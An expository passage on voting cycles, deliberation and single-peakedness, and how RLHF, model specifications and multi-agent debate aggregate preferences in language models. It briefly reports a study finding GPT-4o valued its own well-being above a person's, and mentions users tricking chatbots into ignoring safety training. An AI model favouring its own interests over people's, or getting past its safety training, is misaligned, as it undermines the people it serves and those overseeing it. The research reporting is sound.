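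Some of the best early records came from professional associations whose members rank candidates for president. Regenwetter and colleagues studied such ballots in *The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods* (2007) and found that rival counting rules mostly agreed, which would be surprising if cycles were common.

Larger collections have since become available. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) uses surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and Barbaro and Kurella turned the ratings into orderings. Other researchers have used actual ranked ballots, including those from an online polling service run by Andrew Myers.

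| Record | Source of the rankings | Number examined | Share with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Deemen's review | Various | 265 elections | 9.4% |
| Electoral Reform Society elections | Ranked ballots | 883 sets of three candidates, from 84 elections | 0.7% |
| American ranked-choice elections, 2004–2022 | Ranked ballots | 189 elections | 0.5% (one election) |
| Barbaro and Kurella | Survey ratings | 253 elections | 0.4% (one election) |
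| Online polls with at least 10 votes | Ranked ballots | From an archive of 10,354 polls | 17% |
| Online polls with at least 100 votes | Ranked ballots | Same archive | 2.1% |
| Online polls with at least 300 votes | Ranked ballots | Same archive | 1.2% |

Cycles are therefore rare in large electorates, but the online polls suggest that they are fairly common in small groups. Their rarity in national elections is little evidence that a board of eleven members will avoid them.

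The only cycle among the 189 American elections occurred in a 2021 Minneapolis city council race. Another occurred in a 2022 Oakland school board election, where one of the three majorities was 11,370 to 11,322. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, had earlier found one in a poll about who should be Denmark's prime minister.

The one cycle that Barbaro and Kurella found, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, is doubtful. They drew 10,000 new samples from the Peruvian respondents, and about three quarters had no cycle. When they weighted the respondents to correct for groups the survey had under-represented, the cycle disappeared from every sample.

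### What the counts can miss

Many voters do not rank all the options, and this can hide a cycle in the majority's preferences. Suppose 34 voters rank three plans A, B, C, another 33 rank them B, C, A, and another 33 rank them C, A, B. Majorities of about two to one prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If everyone lists only a first choice, and the count treats unranked plans as tied for last, A beats both B and C by 34 to 33 and the cycle disappears. Ballots that name only one plan can never show a cycle, because the plan with more first choices wins each comparison.

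Incomplete ballots can also create a cycle. Suppose 30 voters rank the plans A, B, C, 22 rank them B, A, C, 15 rank them B, C, A, and 33 rank them C, A, B. Plan A beats both rivals. But if the 22 voters write only "B", their ballots no longer count for A against C. C then beats A by 48 to 30, while A still beats B and B still beats C. Barbaro and Kurella faced the same problem with parties that respondents had not rated. They first put these parties last, then gave them the median rating instead, and cycles remained about as rare.

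The likelihood of a cycle also depends on the number of serious candidates. A cycle requires at least three candidates, and a party that nearly everyone dislikes will rarely be part of one. Barbaro and Kurella found cycles in only 5 of 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates, but this is weaker evidence that cycles are rare than it seems, because many of those sets must have included a party with no chance of winning.

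Their data also omit the two national elections in which earlier researchers had found a probable cycle. The 1994 Danish election took place before the surveys began, and the survey for the 2016 American election collected ratings of only two candidates.

Some voters misreport their rankings to get a better result. Suppose 45 voters rank the plans A, B, C, 30 rank them B, A, C, and 25 rank them C, B, A. B beats both A and C head to head. If the 45 falsely rank B last, C beats B, A beats C and B beats A, so the ballots show a cycle that does not exist in the voters' real preferences. Voters can also hide a real cycle by moving a compromise to the top. Survey respondents have less reason to misreport, and Barbaro and Kurella assume that their ratings are broadly sincere. But they also note that changing the electoral rules could encourage strategic voting, which might produce cycles.

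### Why large electorates rarely cycle

Black's theorem does not explain these results directly, because it requires every voter to fit on the same line, and a large electorate includes voters with almost every possible ordering. Whether a cycle occurs depends on how many people hold the orderings that would produce one.

In the Dutch election of 2017, for example, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327 among Barbaro and Kurella's 938 respondents, and the VVD beat the Greens by 376 to 368. D66 also beat the Greens. The first two margins are small, but they could produce a cycle only if both reversed, with the Greens overtaking the VVD and the VVD overtaking D66. Only 50 respondents ranked the Greens first, the VVD second and D66 last, which is the one ordering that supports both changes. That ordering puts the centrist party last, so it does not fit the line from left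 to right, while about 80 percent of respondents had orderings that did.

Voters judge parties on more than one issue, however. Barbaro and Kurella needed three underlying dimensions to describe the ratings in 49 percent of elections and two in another 34 percent. McKelvey's theorem implies that in such electorates a series of majority votes can usually lead from one package of policies to almost any other. The absence of cycles among parties does not contradict this, because an election offers voters only a few of the possible packages. If only two of the waterworks agents' three packages of pumps and inspections had reached the ballot, one would have won and nobody looking at the votes would have suspected a cycle. Parties, primaries and committee chairs similarly remove most options before the final vote.

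### Moving closer to a single line

Discussion may be one reason so many people's orderings fit on one line. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, thinks it unrealistic to expect discussion to produce consensus, and cites the Quakers as one of very few organizations that manage it. But a group can avoid cycles without consensus if discussion brings its profile closer to single-peaked.

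List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested this with nine Deliberative Polls. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, receives balanced briefing papers, spends a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning experts, and then answers the same questionnaire again. Across the nine polls, participants ranked three to five options on each of 13 issues.

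The measure was *S* = *m*/*n*, where *n* is the number of participants and *m* is the largest number whose orderings fit on one line. For the original waterworks profile, *S* is 2/3, because Ruth's and Sam's orderings fit on the line A–B–C and Tara's does not. Without ties, the lowest possible value of *S* is 2/3 for three options, 1/3 for four and 2/15 for five.

| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average *S* before | Average change |
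|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Electricity policies in six Texas polls; sharing tax revenue around New Haven | 0.486 | +0.141 |
| Moderate | Goals for electricity supply in three Texas polls | 0.308 | +0.116 |
| High | New Haven's airport; Australia's head of state; the British monarchy | 0.751 | −0.006 |

The average change over all 13 issues was +0.101. List and colleagues suggest that people had already discussed the best-known issues so much that a weekend of further discussion made little difference.

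The largest change came in New Haven, where participants ranked four ways for towns to share property-tax revenue: full local control, voluntary agreements, state incentives and state requirements. These have a natural order, from least to most compulsion. The number of participants whose rankings fit on one line rose from 68 to 106 out of 132. But the chance that two random participants shared a first choice barely changed, from about 32 percent before the weekend to 31 percent after it. Across all the issues, this chance fell by an average of 4.6 percentage points.

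The New Haven poll also provides the best evidence that discussion caused the change. Half the participants discussed the airport first, and the other half discussed revenue sharing first. In each half, most or all of the increase on revenue sharing came while that half was discussing it.

Across the polls, *S* rose by 0.147 among participants who knew more about the issue at the end and by 0.052 among those who knew less. This suggests that learning contributed, but people who learn a lot in a weekend probably also differ from the rest in other ways.

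Some of the increase may come from there being fewer ties. A participant with two tied favourites does not have a single-peaked ordering in the strict sense. In the poll for the Texas utility SWEPCO, 149 of the 232 participants had a single favourite policy before the discussion and 224 had one afterwards. If ties at the top counted against single-peakedness, the share of people with a single favourite who fit on the line fell from 63 to 58 percent, and *S* rose because more people had a single favourite. The same calculation for revenue sharing in New Haven gives an increase from 57 to 82 percent, so that result does not depend on ties.

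*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (2021) reports simulations in which discussion moves groups towards *single-plateaued* profiles, where a voter may have several options tied for favourite.

On all 13 issues in the polls, one option already beat or tied with every other before the discussion, even where *S* was as low as 0.24, so the polls do not show discussion removing any actual cycles. List and colleagues claim only that a higher *S* protects a group against cycles that might otherwise arise, and their simulations of a million random profiles support this. Discussion had a more visible effect on the majority winner, which changed on eight of the issues.

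### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

List and colleagues think that discussion works at least partly through *meta-agreement*, or agreement on what the dispute is about. People discussing power stations might come to see the choice as one between low cost and a clean environment, and learn that coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and gas is in between. They can then place the options on a single line from cheapest to cleanest and disagree about which point on it is best, as the waterworks agents did about the number of reserve pumps.

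Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, object that this may be harder to achieve than agreement on the ranking itself. If everyone cared only about cost, and agreed on the costs, they would all have the same ordering. To disagree along a line, they need two values such that any option better on one is worse on the other. Many pairs of values don't meet this condition. The waterworks agents might agree that their dispute is about low cost and durability, but repair plan A is both cheaper and longer-lasting than plan B, so no single scale runs from one value to the other.

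People must also agree on the facts about each option and on what the words mean. Ottonelli and Porello argue that much of politics is disagreement about these things. Supporters and opponents of mandatory maternity leave may both appeal to gender equality because they have different ideas of what equality is. Requiring everyone to describe the choice in the same way would suppress this pluralism. It could also turn a difference between two values into a direct conflict and make anyone who refused the common description look irrational.

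People can agree on a ranking for different reasons. In one of Ottonelli and Porello's examples, feminists who support abortion rights agree with opponents of abortion that certain practices should be banned, but the feminists' reason is that the practices are unsafe. Ottonelli and Porello argue that people can agree in this way while keeping different views of the world. Mongin, who argued that unanimity based on conflicting beliefs should not bind a group, might give the agreement less weight.

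One reply is that discussion can make a profile single-peaked without any meta-agreement, which Ottonelli and Porello accept is possible. List and colleagues describe a second route, in which people adopt the rankings of politicians they identify with. If the politicians' rankings fit on a line, their followers' rankings will too. This reply is consistent with the finding that *S* rose, but it gives up the claim that participants had come to understand the dispute in the same way. List and colleagues answer that copying politicians would not explain why the increase was larger among better-informed participants. Copying might explain part of that difference, however, since better-informed people are also more likely to know what the politicians think.

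*Single-peakedness and semantic dimensions of preferences* (Porello 2016) examines whether orderings that fit on a line are evidence that people share an idea of what the line represents. The Texas results give some reason to doubt that they are. In the SWEPCO poll, the line that fitted the most participants ran from new fossil-fuel plants to wind and solar power, then conservation, and finally buying electricity from elsewhere. This order was the same before and after the discussion, but it is hard to say what it represents. Researchers could test for meta-agreement more directly by asking participants to arrange the options on a scale themselves and explain what its two ends mean.

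## Training objectives and measured preferences of AI systems

Unlike voters and poll participants, who arrive with their preferences, a language model acquires its preferences in training. Part of that training combines the judgments of many people who may disagree. Here, a system prefers A to B if it usually picks A when offered both, whatever happens inside it.

### From raters' choices to a single score

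Developers first train a language model to predict text, and then adjust it to give answers that people like. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which has four steps:

1. The language model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A human rater picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices from many raters.
3. The developers fit a *reward model*, a program that gives every answer a score. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which an answer with score *r* beats an answer with score *s* with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*s*−*r*)). A lead of one point means winning 73 percent of the time.
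4. They train the language model to write answers with high scores, while limiting how far it can move from the model they started with.

The third step ignores who made each choice. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the fitted scores as the utilities of a "mythical user" who would best explain all the choices together. If the raters share a utility function, the mythical user resembles each of them. Otherwise, fitting the scores in effect applies an aggregation rule to their differing preferences.

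Suppose a request has three possible answers, A, B and C. Sixty percent of raters rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. Raters always choose according to their ranking, and each pair of answers comes up equally often. The best-fitting scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, where only the differences between scores matter.

| Comparison | Raters who choose the first answer | Share the scores predict |
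|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

A majority prefers answer A to each of the other answers, but answer B gets the highest score, so the fourth step trains the language model to give B.

We can see why from the average win rates. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons, B wins 70 percent (the average of 40 and 100) and C wins 20 percent. The best-fitting scores reproduce these three averages, even if they get individual pairs wrong. An answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted average, so the scores must rank B first, A second and C third. Ranking options by average win rate gives the same order as the Borda count, which here is 140 points for B, 120 for A and 40 for C per 100 raters. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the scores follow the Borda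 order for any group of raters, assuming unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly.

Reward learning therefore has the same weaknesses as the Borda count. Every rater ranks C below B, yet removing C would put A first, since A beats B by 60 to 40. The result also depends on how often developers show each pair. If four fifths of the comparisons were between A and B, with the rest split equally between the other two pairs, A would come first with 1.54 points to B's 1.25. Developers who choose the comparisons have some of the power of a committee chair who sets the agenda, probably without knowing it.

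Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that raters have a reason to misreport. If just over a third of the majority pretended that B was the worst answer, A would get the highest score. In practice, a rater who sees only a few of many thousands of comparisons would struggle to work out which lie would help.

Raters' choices can conflict for reasons other than different values. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly, but poorer students may miss the information they most need.

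The instructions given to raters can also be hidden context. In one dataset from the developer Anthropic, some comparisons record which answer was more helpful and others record which was less harmful. Pooling them has the same effect as pooling the choices of two people with different aims. To address this, Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score, so that a wide range reveals a conflict. On this dataset, their method detected the conflict between the two instructions. Penalizing answers with a wide range also made the reward model much less likely to favour answers that users had obtained by tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety training.

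An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, find that the formulas engineers choose for fitting data act as voting rules that nobody has debated. They find this across machine learning, including in auctions and recommendation rankings.

### What the comparisons leave out

B may still be the better answer in the example, since it is nobody's last choice. Whether it gives people more utility on average depends on how strongly they feel, which comparisons reveal only indirectly. Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss by a method's *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves, so a distortion of 1 means no loss.

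In this model, each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user picks answer *x* over answer *y* with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(*u*(*x*)−*u*(*y*)))), where β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. With β = 5, a user picks the better answer 99 percent of the time if the utilities differ by 1, but only 73 percent of the time if they differ by 0.2.

Suppose that 31 percent of users get a utility of 1 from answer X and 0 from Y, while the other 69 percent get 0.2 from Y and 0 from X. If the first group chooses X 99.3 percent of the time and the second group chooses it 26.9 percent of the time, X wins 49.3 percent of all comparisons, so Y gets the higher score. But X has an average utility of 0.31 and Y only 0.14. Users with weak preferences choose less consistently, which gives the minority's strong preference extra weight, but not enough for X to win. The developers could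 not detect the problem from these choices, because a population with the roles of X and Y reversed would produce almost the same win rates.

If the majority's preference becomes weaker still, and the minority shrinks to match, the ratio rises from 2.2 towards

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 2.53 when β = 5. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a lower distortion than this. Their other results are for large β and unlimited comparisons:

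| Method | Distortion with no limit on changing the original model | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β, at most of the order of β² | At least exponential in β |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |

With a limit, RLHF's distortion is unbounded if the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

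*Nash learning from human feedback* looks for the policy that does best in head-to-head votes against its strongest rival. In the 60–40 example, that policy chooses A, though B could still be the better choice if the majority only slightly preferred A. The policy chooses each of the three options a third of the time when the raters' rankings form a majority cycle, as those of the waterworks agents do.

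These results are worst cases, so they do not measure how much utility ordinary training loses. The calculation also puts everyone's utilities on the same scale from 0 to 1, which requires the comparisons between people that Robbins rejected. But the results do show how a developer would benefit if every user had the same utility function. Enough comparisons between answers would then recover that function, and RLHF without a limit would pick the best answer.

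### Different systems, different trade-offs

Human raters are only one source of a system's preferences. Developers also write *specifications*, which describe how a system should behave, and often have other language models judge answers against them. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests on which systems trained in these ways behave differently.

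Zhang and colleagues started with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one request, a user who is about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's costs. The researchers put more than 300,000 requests to twelve language models, five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI and one each from Google and xAI.

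For each request, Claude 4 Opus, one of the twelve models, wrote a scale of possible responses from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it). An automated step then matched each model's answer to a point on the scale. Disagreement was measured by the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using the larger of the figures for the two values. A standard deviation of 1.5 or above counted as high disagreement. Six scores of 2 and six of 5 would just reach this threshold, while a single dissenting model would reach it only if the other eleven were all at one end of the scale and it was at the other.

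At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of the requests, and most models diverged substantially on more than 70,000. Some differences corresponded to the models' developers. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models efficiency, and Gemini and Grok emotional depth.

Models from one developer also disagreed. After Zhang and colleagues removed near-duplicates, 26,295 requests produced high disagreement among the five OpenAI models, although OpenAI trains all of them to follow one specification. Three language models then judged whether samples of the five models' answers complied with it. The judges were Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which is itself one of the five:

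| Requests | All five answers comply | None of the five clearly complies |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Part of the explanation is that the specification contains conflicting principles. Models are supposed to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid helping anyone cause harm, and for some requests no answer clearly does both. Systems that share a list of principles therefore don't necessarily share an ordering of outcomes. Two systems can agree that helpfulness and caution are both important and still make opposite choices when they have to trade one for the other.

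The numbers depend heavily on language models as judges. The three models that checked compliance agreed on only 68 to 77 percent of answers. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48 percent of the answers, while the other two found them in about 36 percent. The disagreement scores use scales written by a single model, which also helped write the requests and graded its own answers along with other models' answers.

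Some of the measured differences may also have little to do with values. Claude 4 Opus refused to provide a study plan for synthetic biology that Claude 4 Sonnet was willing to write, mainly because Anthropic had attached a separate safety filter to Opus. Each model received one score per request and value, so the spread includes any variation between a model's answers to the same request. Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to be difficult, so the share with high disagreement, about a quarter, does not apply to everyday use.

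### Larger systems, more similar choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found a trend towards agreement. They drew pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, including "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and required each of 23 language models to choose the outcome it would prefer. They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and combined the answers.

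They then fitted a utility function to each system's choices. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome *x* varies from one answer to the next around an average μ*ₓ*, with standard deviation σ*ₓ*. The chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ[(μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) ÷ √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The better this formula predicts choices that the researchers left out of the fit, the closer the system comes to having a single ordering.

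Larger systems had more coherent preferences. The formula predicted their choices better, and they chose more decisively. For the largest, fewer than 1 percent of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25 percent if a coin toss decided every pair.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that systems with high scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, had utilities more similar to one another than low-scoring systems did, even when they came from different families of models. They suspect that this is because developers train their systems on overlapping collections of text, but they did not test that explanation. All the systems date from before February 2025, so the trend may not hold for later systems.

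This is consistent with the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues found, because they looked for hard comparisons, whereas a list of 500 varied outcomes includes many easy ones. Suppose two systems rank ten outcomes identically, except that one swaps the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. Their rankings have a correlation of 0.94, yet they disagree about all five of those pairs. A group of such systems would rarely disagree about which outcomes are terrible but might often disagree about which good plan to adopt.

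Systems with similar measured utilities can still have conflicting preferences. If two systems both rank "You receive the money" first, their answers match, but "you" refers to a different system in each case, and only one of them can have the money. Some outcomes in the study concern the system itself in this way. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. If two copies of a system both had this preference, they would rank outcomes differently whenever only one copy could benefit. To find out whether systems share an ordering, researchers would have to name the systems when describing outcomes, as in "System 1 receives the money".

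### One ordering or several

So far we have assumed that each system has one ordering and sometimes departs from it at random. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this assumption on seven *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. On each of four tasks, each model compared every possible pair of 50 items. In the two tasks with factual answers, the models chose which of two American cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. In the other two, they chose which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice. The last task came from the Moral Machine, an earlier online experiment with human participants.

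The test relies on a property called *strong stochastic transitivity*. Suppose a system picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time. If its choices come from one set of scores plus random noise with the same distribution for every item, it must pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time, because A's score exceeds C's by more than B's does.

A system that switches between orderings can break this rule. Suppose a system answers from Ruth's ordering of the repair plans (A, B, C) 40 percent of the time, and from Sam's (B, C, A) and Tara's (C, A, B) 30 percent of the time each. It picks A over B in 70 percent of cases and B over C in 70 percent, but it picks A over C in only 40 percent, which is 30 percentage points below the 70 percent minimum that the rule sets.

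Chawla and colleagues averaged these shortfalls over all triples of items, arranging each triple by Borda count. To estimate the shortfalls that chance would produce under a single ordering, they fitted a curve in which the chance of winning depends only on the gap between two items' Borda counts and never falls as the gap grows. They simulated 1,000 sets of choices from this curve and compared the average shortfall in each set with the real average.

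In nearly every combination of model and task, the observed shortfall was larger than a single ordering with equal noise could explain. Repeating the test with the wording and item order held fixed did not remove the excess. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, for example, made circular choices. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

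The departures from a single ordering were often small, however. Within fixed prompts, the typical excess shortfall ranged from 0.02 percentage points for one model comparing cities to 9 points for another on the Moral Machine. With so many repeated comparisons, the test can detect even slight departures.

A system with a single ordering can also break this rule, which requires it to choose A over C at least as often as A over B, if its utilities are noisier for some options than for others. Suppose that A, B and C have average utilities of 1, 0 and −1, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. Under Mazeika and colleagues' formula, the system would choose A over B 92 percent of the time but A over C only 74 percent, because its utility for C varies so much. Unequal noise cannot explain a genuine cycle, since the formula always makes the option with the higher average utility the more frequent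 choice.

Chawla and colleagues looked for several orderings by fitting a mixture of up to five sets of Bradley–Terry scores. In this model, each comparison uses set *k* with probability π*ₖ*. The choice is then a fair coin toss with probability α*ₖ*, to allow for systems that choose at random when they cannot decide, and otherwise follows the scores in that set. The *effective number* of orderings is the exponential of −Σ π*ₖ* ln π*ₖ*. Two equally common orderings give 2, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4.

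| System | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6\* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5\* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8\* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0\* | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Human participants | 2.6 | – | – | – |

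The starred estimates are less reliable because the fitting procedure did not converge properly. The highest estimates are also doubtful because the method recovered up to four orderings well from artificial data but did worse with five. The mixture usually predicted choices between pairs of items left out of the fit at least as well as a single set of scores did, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives.

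On the Moral Machine, the mixture separated two recognizable moral views among the human participants. One, with a weight of 59 percent, protected children and pregnant women. The other, with 26 percent, protected doctors, executives and people who were obeying the law. Gemma 4 31B had only one ordering, which resembled the first view. Gemma 3 12B, an older and smaller system from the same developer, matched neither view. The two systems' overall rankings had a correlation of just 0.06, so systems from the same developer do not necessarily share an ordering.

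A system can produce several orderings because its knowledge is inconsistent, not because it has several sets of values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver 41st among the 50 cities in its most common ordering and third in two others, although the correct rank is about 19th. Other systems may also have inconsistent knowledge of these cities.

The mixture also fails to explain all the results. In eight of the 28 combinations of system and task, it reduced to a single ordering. One of these was Gemma 4 31B on the Moral Machine, even though the transitivity test had rejected a single ordering with equal noise there too. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise that affects several comparisons in the same way could look like multiple orderings. They describe their orderings as a way to predict choices and make no claim about what happens inside a system. The largest system they tested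 has about 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so stronger systems may well behave differently.

If a system switches between orderings, a group of three systems could behave like six or seven people who take turns to speak. Copies of one system could also disagree, since a user or a colleague receives only one answer at a time. A ranking averaged over hundreds of answers would not show these differences.

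### From a ranking to behaviour

A single ranking can still summarize many choices well. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven language models to choose between outcomes in four areas. Three involved saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, or animals of different species, and the fourth involved government policies. One ranking per model and area predicted an average of 94.4 percent of held-out choices. This is compatible with Chawla and colleagues' results, because a ranking can identify the usual choice in most pairs and still be wrong about how often the model makes it.

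Zhou and Ackerman tested whether these rankings affect anything besides answers to questions about preferences. For an imaginary competition, they had the models write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models compared the two entries without knowing which outcome each was written for.

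| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong request for effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance (95 percent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6 percent). Offering a high-ranked outcome also did not improve the writing compared with offering none. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. There may still be a very small effect. The models may also have given no weight to an imaginary sponsor's promise, but they did not simply ignore the sponsor, because they wrote worse when success would fund something harmful.

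Measured preferences may predict some kinds of behaviour better than others. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time. This task resembles the original questionnaire, since both ask for a choice. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. It would therefore be risky to infer from a ranking of outcomes that a system will work hard for its favourite or argue for it in a group.

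The format of the question also affects the preferences measured. These studies of rankings all forced systems to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) also let 24 language models answer "equal preference" or "depends". They first asked the models to compare 16 values in the abstract, such as truthfulness against privacy, and then presented dilemmas in which the same values conflicted. For each model, they ranked the values once by its stated preferences and once by its choices in the dilemmas, and measured the correlation between the two rankings.

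When models had to choose a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two varied widely. When only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers, the correlation generally rose, for example from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B, probably because the models no longer had to invent a preference between values they did not clearly rank. When the dilemmas allowed neutral answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because they seldom chose a side and so left too few choices to rank the values reliably.

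On the abstract questions, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48 percent to 100 percent across models. An ordering has to be complete, so a system that answers "depends" has not given one. That answer may be reasonable, since whether truthfulness outweighs privacy depends on whose secret it is. A more detailed description of the outcomes might produce a definite choice. But a researcher who forces a choice on the vague questions will get a complete ranking whether or not the system has one.

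Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before it faced the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring its choices closer to the ranking, and the Claude models' choices moved further away. The researchers cite earlier work by Liu and colleagues (2025) in which similar instructions improved agreement by about 23 percent with three values but only about 4 percent with six. Developers who want several systems to follow a common ordering may therefore need to do more than write it into the systems' instructions, especially if it includes many values.

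## Experiments with AI groups on questions that have a right answer

Researchers usually test groups of language models on questions with known answers, such as school arithmetic or medical examinations, and tell every agent to answer correctly. Every member should then prefer the right answer to all the others, and this shared preference takes the place of a common ordering. Such a group is close to a team in Marschak's sense. If it fails, the likely causes are missing knowledge, faulty reasoning or the way the group combines its members' answers.

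### Votes, debates and judges

Most experiments use one of these designs:

- *Vote.* Several agents answer independently, and the most common answer wins. The agents can be different models or repeated samples from one model, whose answers vary because it picks its words partly at random. Engineers call voting over repeated samples self-consistency.
- *Debate.* The agents answer independently, read one another's answers and revise their own. They vote after a fixed number of rounds or continue until they agree.
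- *Judge.* One agent reads what the others wrote and decides.

In about a fifth of the studies that *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) surveys, the agents talk until they all agree. In 13 percent, a judge weighs their arguments.

Researchers have often compared a debate among several agents with one answer from one model. But five agents that answer in three rounds produce 15 answers, so they might do better only because they had more attempts. A fairer test samples 15 answers from one model and takes the most common one.

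Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two effects by counting the votes before the debate began. They used five copies of a small model on seven tests:

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Five answers and a vote | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |
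| Two rounds through a central agent | 65.5% | 60.9% |

The plain vote did best with both models, although it used less computation than any of the debates. With Qwen, the vote and two rounds of debate had nearly identical averages on six of the seven tests, but on arithmetic the vote scored 99 percent and the debate 76. With Llama, the vote was ahead on five of the seven tests.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which agents treat every answer they read as further evidence. Suppose an agent holds three counters for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60 percent of the time. It reads five answers from agents like itself and adds a counter for each. On average, three of the five are right, so it ends up with six counters for the right answer and four for the wrong one, which is still 60 percent. A particular debate may move towards the truth or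 away from it, but the expected belief stays where it started, a property that makes the process a martingale.

Five independent agents who are each right 60 percent of the time reach the right answer by majority vote 68 percent of the time, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. A debate that makes their answers more alike without making them more accurate reduces this advantage.

The theorem assumes that agents count answers without judging the arguments for them. Agents who could recognize a good argument would move towards the truth on average. But in the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents hardly changed from round to round. When Choi and colleagues froze each right answer as soon as an agent gave it, Qwen's average rose to between 82 and 84 percent. This requires knowing the answers, but it shows that the agents often found the right answer and failed to keep it.

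### Debate at equal cost

Counting answers understates how much computation a debate takes, because the agents also read one another's messages. Developers measure both reading and writing in *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model processes. Over three rounds, including the first, five agents write 15 answers in total and read another agent's answer 40 times. In a test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, such a debate used as many tokens as about 22 independent answers.

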